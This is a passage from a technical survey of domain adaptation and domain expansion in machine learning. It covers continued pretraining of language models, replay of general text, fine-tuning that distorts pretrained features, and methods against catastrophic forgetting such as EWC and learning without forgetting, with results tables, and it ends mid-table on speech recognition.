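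These figures are still slightly optimistic. Lalou and colleagues chose the settings with label-free scores, but they used target accuracy to decide which score to pair with each method.

The best score in their tests was circular validation, which Ganin and colleagues used for DANN. It trains a second model on the target pseudo-labels and tests it on the source data. Its correlation with target accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for importance-weighted source accuracy and almost none for confidence, DEV and soft neighbourhood density. Even on the two best scores, a model with a nearly perfect result could have a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

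### Shifts that occur in real use

Many of these tests use artificial shifts, such as from photographs to clip art. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, used shifts that arise in practice, such as a new hospital or a later year. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets and chose settings using labelled data from additional domains, such as another hospital. This is fair, but it requires labels from several domains.

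Higher is better in every row of the table, but the measures differ between rows.

| Task and new domain | No unlabelled data | DANN | Best result with unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue, new hospital | 82.0 | 68.4 | 91.4 |
| Land use from satellites, later years | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 |
| Animal species, new cameras | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 |
| Wealth from satellites, new countries | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
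| Wheat heads, new fields | 50.5 | Not tested | 49.3 |
| Activity of molecules, new structures | 28.3 | 20.4 | 27.5 |
| Toxic comments, demographic groups | 66.6 | Not tested | 66.9 |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.9 |

Only the first two rows show a clear improvement. Faulty code probably doesn't explain the failures, because all but one of the methods beat the baseline on a standard shift from photographs to sketches.

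Both successes were in image classification and used unlabelled images from the target domain itself, whereas the unlabelled images for the animal cameras came from cameras outside the target. Both also relied on *data augmentation*, which trains a network on altered copies of its images. For the tumour images, random colour changes imitated the different stains that hospitals use. These changes alone raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, and the unlabelled data then added a smaller gain.

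The same two methods, SwAV and Noisy Student, worked in both cases. SwAV first trains the network on unlabelled images with a self-supervised task, then fine-tunes it on labelled source images. Noisy Student trains a teacher fully on source labels before the teacher produces any pseudo-labels. Methods that updated pseudo-labels at every step did worse than the baseline on both datasets, perhaps because they learned from poor early predictions. Having only two successes makes it hard to tell which of these shared features mattered most.

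The unlabelled images still contained plenty of useful information. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with the true labels for these images, the land-use score rose to 58.7 and the animal score to 44.0.

Kalluri and colleagues found a similar result with another real shift. They trained networks to recognise types of place in photographs from America and tested them on photographs from Asia. All four adaptation methods did worse than no adaptation with each of three pretraining datasets.

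### What adaptation adds to a strong pretrained model

Most of the image tests above started from ResNet-50, a 2015 network, so their accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. Better networks reduce the need for adaptation. On a shift from photographs to clip art, Kalluri and colleagues found that the best adaptation method raised accuracy by 20% in relative terms for ResNet-50, but by only 7% for Swin, a newer network of similar size. Swin without adaptation scored 55.5%, above the best published result for an adapted ResNet-50 (54.5%).

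More unlabelled data didn't restore the gains. Using a quarter of the target images usually gave accuracy within one point of using them all. On the clip-art shift, doubling the labelled source data added about 9 points, while doubling the unlabelled target data added less than half a point. This plateau is compatible with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, which gives only an upper limit on the error. Kalluri and colleagues see a conflict because, under that theory, they expect more target data to reduce the error. The experiments used each method's default settings and chose checkpoints using the test images, so they don't show what a developer without target labels would achieve.

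More recently, *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) started from vision models with about 300 million to 6 billion parameters. As in Cheon and colleagues' tests, the task was to label the pixels of Cityscapes scenes after training on GTA images. The method keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains a small added module and an output part. To adapt the model, it also uses object outlines from SAM and a teacher's pseudo-labels on target images. The table gives mIoU scores, and its first two rows show earlier methods that used smaller networks.

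| Method or pretrained model | Without target images | With target images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAFormer | 52.3 | 68.3 | 16.0 |
| HRDA | 57.4 | 73.8 | 16.4 |
| CLIP, large | 62.4 | 72.0 | 9.6 |
| EVA02, large | 67.8 | 76.7 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2, large | 70.7 | 76.9 | 6.2 |
| InternVL-C, 6 billion parameters | 71.0 | 77.0 | 6.0 |
| RADIO, giant | 71.9 | 78.2 | 6.3 |

Adaptation still helped every model, but the strongest ones gained about 6 points instead of 16. DINOv2 scored higher without target images than DAFormer did with them. A developer who can switch to a better pretrained model should therefore do that first and use it as the baseline for any adaptation method.

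The target images probably contribute less than the full 6 points, because the adapted versions also had SAM's outlines. Wei and colleagues were testing their own method, and they chose at least one setting, the size of the added module, by its score on labelled target images. The 6-point gain is similar to CoMA's lead over its best pretrained teacher on Office-Home.

Both results involve street scenes or everyday objects, which large pretraining datasets probably cover well. Adaptation may help more in domains those datasets cover poorly, such as images from an unusual medical scanner.

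## Adapting pretrained language models with unlabelled text

Language models are well suited to unsupervised adaptation because their pretraining task, predicting words, needs no labels. If a model performs poorly on text from a domain, a developer can use *continued pretraining*, which means training it further on the same task with unlabelled text from that domain.

Suppose a developer wants to sort reviews of kitchen appliances into favourable and unfavourable ones, but has labels only for book reviews. The basic procedure has three steps:

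1. The developer trains a pretrained model further on unlabelled kitchen reviews.
2. The developer adds a classification head and fine-tunes the model on labelled book reviews.
3. The model classifies kitchen reviews.

### Two ways to learn from raw text

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Older models such as BERT, from 2018, learn by filling gaps. A program hides a random set M of the tokens, usually 15% of them, and the model predicts each one from the tokens that remain visible:

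L_masked = −(1/|M|) Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | visible tokens), over all i in M

Most current models predict each of the T tokens in a text from the ones before it:

L_next = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

In both cases, giving the right token a probability of 50% costs 0.69, and giving it 5% costs 3.0.

Neither loss uses sentiment labels, but training on either can help a sentiment classifier. For example, the word "rustproof" may never occur in the labelled book reviews, but in kitchen reviews it often appears near "love" and "recommend", which book reviewers also use. A model has to learn such associations to predict words well, so its features for "rustproof" may come to resemble those for other words of praise. A head trained on book reviews can then treat "rustproof" as praise. Structural correspondence learning relied on the same idea.

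The method depends on a word's context being related to the label. In a review, "sharp" and "blunt" both fit the gap in "the knife is ___", so the model can tell them apart only if the rest of the review differs.

### Early results on old texts and tweets

Han and Eisenstein (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling*, applied this procedure to English from the 15th to 17th centuries. The task was to identify each word's part of speech, with training labels only for 20th-century text. Their method, AdaptaBERT, first trained BERT to fill gaps in the historical text and an equal amount of modern text, then fine-tuned it on the modern labels. The table gives accuracy, where "familiar" words are those that occur in the labelled modern text.

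| Model | Historical text | Familiar words | Unfamiliar words | Modern text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with fixed features, modern labels | 77.7% | 83.7% | 61.0% | 91.4% |
| BERT fine-tuned on modern labels | 85.3% | 90.4% | 71.1% | 98.2% |
| AdaptaBERT | 89.8% | 90.8% | 86.8% | 98.2% |
| BERT fine-tuned on historical labels | 98.8% | Not comparable | Not comparable | 92.4% |

AdaptaBERT closed a third of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and a model trained with historical labels. Almost all the improvement came from unfamiliar words. Of the occurrences of unfamiliar words, 82% were words that also appeared in the unlabelled historical text, so the model had been trained on them in context.

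Many of the remaining errors came from a conditional shift. The historical labels distinguish the "to" in "going to study" from the "to" in "going to Italy", while the modern ones give every "to" the same special label. AdaptaBERT made 5,337 errors on this word.

AdaptaBERT's accuracy on modern text stayed at 98.2%, while the model trained on historical labels scored 92.4%. Han and Eisenstein attribute the lower score to catastrophic forgetting. But that model never trained on the modern labels, so the difference in labelling rules may explain part of the gap. AdaptaBERT had the advantage of training on modern text in its first step and on modern labels in its second.

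Gains were smaller in a second test, where the model was trained on labelled news and then had to find names in tweets. Adapting the model to the task's training tweets and a million others raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed names and false alarms, from 57.7 to 60.0. When the unlabelled text included the test tweets, the score was 62.8. The test tweets came from a short period and covered two subjects, so the same names probably recurred.

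### Whether the domain of the text matters

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested whether extra training helps regardless of what the text is about. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 2 to 8 billion tokens from each of four domains, then fine-tuned it on two tasks per domain. As a control, they repeated the test with text from an irrelevant domain, such as product reviews for the biomedical tasks. They also tried extra training on the task's own training texts without the labels. All scores are F1.

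| Task | No extra text | Relevant domain | Irrelevant domain | Task's own text | Relevant domain, then task's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Sentence roles in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Purpose of citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Relations in computer science papers | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
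| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| News topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Further training on irrelevant text lowered the score on five tasks and raised it on two, so the content of the text usually mattered. The gains from relevant text were largest in computer science, whose vocabulary differs greatly from that of RoBERTa's original training text. RoBERTa had already trained on a lot of news, and training on more slightly raised its loss on news. The largest gain, on a citation task, is imprecise because the test set had only 139 examples.

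The task's own text is much smaller, and training on it was nearly 60 times faster than training on a whole domain. But the benefit was specific to the task. When Gururangan and colleagues swapped the texts of the two biomedical tasks, the score for chemical–protein relations fell from 82.6 to 80.4, below the score with no extra text. A compromise that took less computation than training on the whole domain was to search the domain for sentences similar to those in the task. With 500 such sentences for each task sentence, the citation score was 75.5, as good as training on the whole domain.

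In these experiments, the labelled examples came from the target task. The results therefore show what unlabelled text adds when labelled target examples are already available, which is an easier problem than adapting a model from book reviews to kitchen reviews.

### Training on both losses together

Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, studied the harder problem, using 12 pairs of product types. After continued pretraining on target reviews, they kept the gap-filling task going during fine-tuning:

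L = λ L_label(source) + (1 − λ) L_masked(target), where λ = n/(n + m)

Here n and m are the numbers of source and target reviews in each batch. There were eight target reviews for every source review, so λ was 1/9.

| Method | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source only | 89.9% |
| Continued pretraining, then adversarial alignment as in DANN | 87.7% |
| Continued pretraining, then source labels | 90.8% |
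| Continued pretraining, then both losses (UDALM) | 91.7% |

UDALM cut the error rate from 10.1% to 8.3%. Adversarial alignment made the domains harder to tell apart but did worse than no adaptation, even though it was the only method that Karouzos and colleagues had to tune extensively. UDALM had the lowest target error, although its estimated divergence between domains was almost the same as the source-only model's. This is another sign that good adaptation doesn't require a low divergence.

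Han and Eisenstein had also tried alternating between the two kinds of training and found no significant improvement, so the benefit may depend on the task.

Developers without target labels can also use the combined loss to decide when to stop training. Stopping at its lowest value gave 91.7%, compared with 91.3% for stopping at the lowest source loss. But always training for ten passes worked just as well, so this is weak evidence that developers can use the combined loss to choose between models.

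### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer, including the features that continued pretraining has just adapted. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed the resulting damage in a network with two linear layers. A small version has a single feature and a head v:

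z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, prediction = v·z

Suppose x₁ counts words of praise that book reviewers use, x₂ counts words of praise found only in kitchen reviews, and the correct score is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Continued pretraining has made the feature respond equally to both, so b₁ = b₂ = 1. A head of v = 2 would give the correct score in both domains, but the new head starts at v = 0.

In the labelled book reviews, x₂ is always 0. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, so b₂ never changes. Training on these reviews increases both v and b₁. With very small training steps, v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1. Training ends when v·b₁ = 2, at b₁ = 1.60 and v = 1.25.

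| Training | b₁ | b₂ | v | Score for a book word (correct: 2) | Score for a kitchen word (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at once | 1.60 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Head only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Head first, then all weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The fine-tuned model fits the book reviews perfectly but scores praise in kitchen reviews too low, because fine-tuning changed both b₁ and the head when it should have changed only the head.

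The remedy is to train only the head first, with the features fixed (*linear probing*), and then fine-tune all the weights. In the example, the head reaches 2 in the first stage, which leaves no error, so the second stage changes nothing. Real features are imperfect, so some error remains after the first stage, but it is smaller, and fine-tuning should therefore distort the features less. Kumar and colleagues' proof that the remedy works covers only perfect features.

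They also tested it on ten shifts between image datasets.

| Training | Average accuracy, training distribution | Average accuracy, new distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the head beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, all but two new test sets built to closely resemble the old ones. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because even when Kumar and colleagues used labels from the new distribution to decide when to stop, fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training only the head. On one dataset where they measured the features directly, the two-stage method changed them about a twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

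Fixed features tended to beat full fine-tuning on images, but language models may behave differently, since full fine-tuning did better on historical English. This is consistent with the theory, in which fixed features have an advantage only if they already suit the task. UDALM offers a different protection by continuing to train the features of target words on target text while the model learns from source labels.

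### Mixing general text with the new

Developers now often mix the domain text with general text like that used in pretraining, a practice called *replay*. Replay is usually meant to prevent forgetting, but it can also improve performance in the new domain. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained small language models on 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million distinct tokens from the target domain. To match the loss achieved with replay, a model trained without it would have needed 1.87 times as much target text for instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, replay improved the accuracy of answers in Basque by 2%.

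One likely reason is that a model overfits when it trains repeatedly on a small collection of text. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, the loss on unseen domain text began to rise after about five passes through the domain text alone. Repeating the same text more than 30 times did much less harm when it was a small share of general training. Kotha and Liang found that replay helped less, or not at all, when the original pretraining had already included much of the target text.

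Mixing general text into the training data doesn't always improve performance on the new domain. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that the share of general text barely affected the loss on the new domain, though adding it reduced forgetting.

*Midtraining* is a phase between general pretraining and fine-tuning that mixes specialized text with general text. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, compared this mixture with a complete switch to specialized text. They trained a 160-million-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on Python code.

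| Training before fine-tuning | Loss on Python | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| General text only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 20% code, from early in training | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| 100% code, from late in training | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The mixture did better on both measures with roughly half as much code. But it also began much earlier, so this comparison can't separate the effects of mixing and timing. In further tests, the effect of the mixture depended on when it began. A mixture with 80% code worked best when it began early, but did substantially worse than one with 10% when both began late.

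### The learning rate changes the answer

The learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, so text seen late changes the weights less. Suppose the rate falls linearly from 1 to 0 and domain text makes up 10% of all training. If the domain text comes alone at the end, the average rate for that text is 0.05. If it is mixed equally with general text over the last 20% of training, the average is 0.10. Adding general text can therefore help simply because the domain text then starts earlier.

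*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compared schedules for continued training on mathematical text, keeping the total training and the amount of mathematics fixed. When the learning rate fell throughout continued training, mixing in general text gave a lower loss on mathematics than ending with only mathematical text. When the rate stayed constant, ending with only mathematical text worked best. The lowest losses came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics began and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs, the best decay occupied the last 10% to 40% of the period with mathematical text.

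This doesn't explain all of Kotha and Liang's results. Replay still helped when the learning rate stayed level until the last tenth of training, with a benefit equivalent to having up to 2.06 times as much target text. Their models were at greater risk of overfitting because they trained repeatedly on a tiny target collection, whereas the mathematics experiments used each text at most once.

Developers who download a finished model usually get one whose learning rate has already decayed, so they have to raise it again to continue training. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, a single continuous schedule used target text 2.8 to 9.9 times as efficiently as separate pretraining and fine-tuning. They therefore ask companies to release checkpoints from before the final decay. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) describes a schedule designed for this, with a long constant phase from which training can resume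 and a short decay for each deployed version.

### Choosing what to replay

With a fixed amount of training, every general passage takes the place of a domain passage. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the two compete for places in each batch according to these scores:

score of a domain passage = current loss − loss of a model specialized in the domain

score of a general passage = current loss − loss of the original model

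For a domain passage, the score is the model's current loss minus the specialist's loss, which measures how much the model still has to learn. For a general passage, it is the current loss minus the original model's loss, which measures how much the model has forgotten. Suppose a legal passage has a loss of 2.1 under the current model and 1.9 under the specialist, while a news passage has a loss of 2.6 under the current model and 2.3 under the original. The news passage scores 0.3 and the legal passage 0.2, so the news passage goes into the batch. At the start the model has forgotten nothing, so every general passage scores 0 and domain text fills most of the batch.

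Thede and colleagues adapted a model with 12 billion parameters to legal text. When general text made up a fixed 10% of the training data, the loss on general text rose by 0.125. Their method performed equally well on legal text and raised the loss on general text by only 0.071, or 43% less. It also removed the need to try several shares of general text, but the developer has to train the specialist first, and each step requires scoring twice as many passages as the model trains on.

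The original training text often isn't available. For the Qwen models, Thede and colleagues substituted another company's pretraining data. This worked well as measured by loss, but gave a smaller advantage on tests of the models' abilities. The original model can also write the replay text itself. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), this completely prevented forgetting in a very small model that learned four simple tasks, such as addition and sorting, one after another. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found less forgetting when the same amount of replay text covered a wider range of facts.

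### Small collections and earlier starts

A company's manuals may contain too little text for continued pretraining to work. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found simple continued pretraining on a small collection ineffective. It instead uses a language model to write a much larger collection based on the original documents, then trains on that. The new texts can state each fact in many ways and relate it to other facts. The model writes with the source documents in its context to reduce the risk of inventing facts.

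According to *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), an earlier method of this kind generates text about the relations between people, places and things in the documents. It improved accuracy roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling added about the same number of points but took twice as much new text as the last. *Synthetic Mixed Training* adds invented questions and answers, which may teach a model to use facts as well as store them. *SPA* (2026) expands the documents with a set of carefully written prompts and doesn't use the test questions, so the synthetic text can't be tailored to the test.

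A developer who trains a model from scratch can include the domain text from the beginning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* mixed 300-million-token collections of domain text into pretraining on 200 billion tokens, repeating them many times, and then fine-tuned on the same text. These models matched the best result of fine-tuning alone with 1.40 to 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens, depending on the domain. On mathematical proofs, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion that was trained on proofs only in fine-tuning. When domain text was scarcer, introducing it later in pretraining worked better. The smaller model costs less to run, but the saving covers the extra training cost only after about a trillion tokens of use, so few organisations would benefit financially.

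### Adapting through examples in the prompt

A developer can also adapt a language model without changing its weights by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. This can't cause forgetting, since the model stays the same, but the examples take up space in every request. Because the examples include answers, they can also show the model a new labelling rule. A few labelled sentences might teach it how "to" is labelled in the historical texts, which unlabelled text could not do.

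It isn't obvious how far this ability extends beyond the tasks in a model's training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simple case. Each prompt contained up to 50 pairs (x, y) with y = w·x, where x is a list of ten numbers and w is a direction in ten-dimensional space. The model had to work out w from the pairs and predict y for a new x. The distribution of x stayed the same, so a new w is a pure conditional shift.

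Goddard and colleagues trained small transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested them on all directions. When the limit was below about 120 degrees, the models did well on new directions within it and worse on those outside. Above that, they did about equally well on all directions, including those opposite the centre of the range. When the answers contained random noise, this threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

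These limits exclude less of the space than they seem to. In ten dimensions, 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of a given one, and 99% lie within 135. The models therefore generalized fully only after training on almost all of the space, although the directions left out were the ones least like the rest.

Specialization also had an advantage when the prompt contained few examples. Models trained on a narrow range of tasks then beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, on tasks within that range. They had learned which answers were likely there, but this led to errors outside the range. Models trained on too few distinct tasks learned those tasks but couldn't handle new ones, even within the range.

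A large language model has trained on widely varied tasks, but nobody can measure how far that training is from a new domain such as a hospital's notes. A developer can still test in-context learning with a few dozen labelled examples, putting some in the prompt and holding back the rest to check the model's answers. If the model does poorly, continued pretraining on the domain's unlabelled text can teach it the missing vocabulary and facts, and the prompt can still give the labelling rule.

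## Domain expansion: learning a new domain without losing the old one

A developer who still has the labelled day images can train on day and night images together to make the road camera work at both times. Domain expansion is for developers who don't have the old images.

In domain expansion, as Jung and colleagues define it, supervised training on new-domain data alone must produce one network that works well in both domains without information about which domain an input comes from. If that information were available, a developer could, for example, keep a network trained on daytime images and switch to a fine-tuned copy at night. This would work even for images whose correct label differs between the two domains.

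Domain expansion is the two-domain case of continual learning. It is closely related to *domain-incremental learning*, in which several domains arrive one after another while the task stays the same.

### Why fine-tuning erases earlier learning

Fine-tuning changes whichever weights lower the loss on the new data, including weights that the old domain depends on. The loss includes no old data, so nothing in training counteracts the damage. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels they had rearranged in a fixed way, then on digits with a different rearrangement. Performance on the first set fell sharply and kept falling as training continued.

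A milder form of forgetting occurs in ordinary training. Jung, Ju and colleagues (2016), in *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the loss on one batch of 100 images as a network trained on 50,000. The loss fell whenever the network trained on that batch, then rose until it trained on the batch again. Each pass through the data reverses this forgetting in ordinary training, but in domain expansion the network no longer trains on the old data.

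### Less-forgetful learning

Jung and colleagues' method, *less-forgetful learning*, tries to keep the old network's features while the new network learns. For the road camera, it works like this:

1. The developer copies the daytime network. One copy stays unchanged as a reference, and the other becomes the starting point for the new network.
2. The developer freezes the new network's final layer, which turns features into classes.
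3. The program passes each labelled night image x through both networks and compares their features just before the final layer.
4. It adjusts the new network's earlier layers to reduce the label loss plus a penalty on the distance between the two sets of features:

L = L_label(x) + λ · ½‖f_old(x) − f_new(x)‖²

Freezing the final layer keeps the boundaries between classes in place. If a day image's features also stay nearly the same, the network will usually classify it as before. After training, the developer discards the reference copy, so the finished network is no larger than the original.

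The label loss and the penalty conflict when the old network misclassifies a night image. Lowering the label loss requires moving the image's features towards the right class, which increases the penalty. The value of λ determines the relative weight of the two terms.

The method needs to preserve the features of day images, but it can measure only those of night images. This works when the features of both depend on the same weights to a similar degree. Suppose a feature uses colour, and the colour signal has a strength of 1 by day and 0.1 at night. If training changes the weight on colour by 0.5, the feature changes by 0.05 for night images and by 0.5 for day images. The penalty is only 0.00125, but the same formula would give 0.125 for day images, 100 times as much. Training can therefore seriously damage the features of day images while the penalty stays small.

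### Protecting the important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, limits changes to the weights instead of the features. It minimises:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ,old is the old value of weight i, and Fᵢ is that weight's importance in the old domain. Fᵢ comes from the *Fisher information matrix*:

Fᵢ = average over old data of (∂ log p(y|x, θ)/∂θᵢ)²

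Near the end of training, this approximates the curvature of the old loss, which is how steeply that loss rises when the weight moves in either direction.

The penalty has a justification in probability theory. If A is the old data and B the new, Bayes' rule gives:

log p(θ|A, B) = log p(B|θ) + log p(θ|A) + constant

The first term on the right is minus the new loss, and the second contains everything the old data imply about the weights. The second term is too complicated to compute exactly, so EWC approximates it with the logarithm of a bell curve centred on the old weights, which gives the squared penalty. The curve is narrow for weights with a large Fᵢ and wide for the rest.

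A network with two weights illustrates the benefit. Suppose both weights start at 0, changing them raises the old loss by ½(10θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²), and the new loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)². The new loss is zero when the weights add up to 1, and changing θ₂ raises the old loss far less than an equal change to θ₁.

| Training | θ₁ | θ₂ | Rise in old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
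| Plain fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| EWC with λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

At the same level of damage to the old task, a network trained with EWC learns the new task almost completely, while one trained with the equal penalty learns little of it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern on the rearranged digits, where an equal penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new set properly, whereas EWC did well on both sets.

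EWC only partly removes the need for old data, because someone has to calculate Fᵢ from those data while they are still available. A developer who downloads a network can't use EWC unless the publisher also supplies the Fᵢ values. Jung and colleagues add that a weight with an Fᵢ near zero has almost no protection, however large λ is. The formula also treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for damage from changing several weights together.

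### Protecting the outputs

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, preserve the network's outputs. Their method was designed for adding a new task, such as recognising bird species, to a network that already classifies objects. The program records the old network's class probabilities for every new image. It adds a head for the new task and trains that head alone at first, then trains the whole network on:

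L = L_new + λ L_old, where L_old = −Σ_c y′_c log ŷ′_c

y is the recorded probability of old class c, and ŷ is the network's current probability for it. The marks mean that the program first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% become 70%, 22% and 7%, so the less likely classes have more influence.

This design gives each task its own head, so a user has to know which head to read. In domain expansion, both domains share one head, and the recorded outputs can contradict the new labels. Ghorbani, Khorram and Hansen (2019), in *Domain Expansion in DNN-based Acoustic Models for Robust Speech Recognition*, use a version for this case:

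L = (1 − λ) L_label + λ L_match

L_match compares the new network's outputs with the old network's. With T = 1, this is the same as training on a blend of the true label and the old prediction. Suppose an image shows a 7, but the old network gives "1" a probability of 80% and "7" only 10%. With λ = 0.4, the blended target is 64% for "7" and 32% for "1", so the new network still learns the right answer. If λ is above about 0.59, the blended target gives "1" a higher probability than "7".

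Like less-forgetful learning, output matching works best when the new images resemble the old ones. Li and Hoiem tested this with a network trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. The table shows its accuracy on those classes after it learned each new task.

| New task | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without forgetting | Training on both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 57.0% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
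| Bird species | 57.0% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 57.1% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% |

When the new task was recognizing digits, learning without forgetting lost 7.3 points on the old task, while training on both datasets lost almost nothing. One network could therefore do both tasks, but the old network's outputs on digit images contained too little information about how it classified objects.

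The initial phase of training only the new head also reduced forgetting. After plain fine-tuning on bird species, accuracy on the old domain was 50.9% with this phase and 42.5% without it. This fits the finding by Kumar and colleagues that fine-tuning with an untrained head distorts good features.

### How the methods compare on images

Jung and colleagues compared these methods on two digit datasets, with MNIST as the old domain and SVHN house numbers as the new one. They modified Learning without Forgetting so that it used a single head.

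| Training | Old domain (MNIST) | New domain (SVHN) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network, no further training | 99.3% | 31.0% | 65.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.9% | 87.8% | 73.9% |
| Fine-tuning the final layer only | 67.4% | 52.0% | 59.7% |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 80.3% | 86.6% | 83.4% |
| EWC | 94.2% | 79.3% | 86.7% |
| Modified learning without forgetting | 94.8% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
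| Less-forgetful, λ = 0.0016 | 97.4% | 83.8% | 90.6% |
| Less-forgetful, λ = 0.00078 | 95.2% | 85.9% | 90.6% |
| Less-forgetful, λ = 0.00039 | 90.9% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| Less-forgetful, λ = 0.0002 | 85.3% | 88.6% | 86.9% |

Plain fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy on the old digits by 39 points. Less-forgetful learning with the strongest penalty lowered it by only 2 points, and was 4 points less accurate than fine-tuning on the new digits. It matched the modified learning-without-forgetting method on the new digits and made half as many errors on the old ones. Training only the final layer did badly in both domains because it moved the boundaries between classes but did not improve the network's features for house numbers.

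Moving from MNIST to SVHN was probably an easy test of retention. SVHN is more varied, and Jung and colleagues found that a network trained only on SVHN performed better on average across the two domains than one trained only on MNIST. Training on SVHN therefore preserves much of what MNIST requires. Moving from varied images to simple ones would be a harder test.

The differences were much smaller when the old domain was colour images from CIFAR-10 and the new domain was greyscale versions of other CIFAR-10 images.

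| Training | Colour | Grey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network, no further training | 77.8% | 64.1% | 71.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.4% | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 72.4% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| EWC | 75.6% | 72.2% | 73.9% |
| Modified learning without forgetting | 75.9% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| Less-forgetful, λ = 0.0016 | 75.8% | 73.7% | 74.8% |

Plain fine-tuning gave a lower average than leaving the network unchanged. The four protective methods scored within 1.4 points of one another, and each has only one reported score, so their order could be due to chance. In a third test, the old domain was ImageNet photographs of normal brightness and the new one was unusually dark or bright photographs. Less-forgetful learning scored 85.0% on the old domain and 84.4% on the new, compared with 83.9% and 83.2% for modified learning without forgetting. But the new domain had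 only 505 test images, so the 1.2-point lead there amounts to about six images.

Li and Hoiem ranked the two methods differently. In their main comparison, on the image network AlexNet, less-forgetful learning scored 0.4 to 2.6 points lower than learning without forgetting on the new task, with mixed results on the old one. They gave each task its own head, as learning without forgetting was designed to do, while Jung and colleagues tested a version modified to use one head.

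Choosing λ is a practical problem for all these methods. The researchers could measure the trade-off shown in the tables because they had test images from the old domain. A developer without any old data can't tell whether a given λ has lowered performance on the old domain by 2 points or 14. Even a small labelled sample of old images would help, although the developer could then also train on some of it.

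### Learning new accents

Ghorbani and colleagues tested domain expansion in speech recognition. They trained a network on 100 hours of mostly American English, then on more than 28 hours of Australian, Indian or Hispanic English. The table shows the percentage of words the system got wrong. The last two columns show the average error rate across American English and the new accent.

| Training | American | Australian | Average, Australian | Average, Indian | Average, Hispanic |
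|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.1 | 23.0 | 15.6 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.3 | 9.6 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 13.8 |
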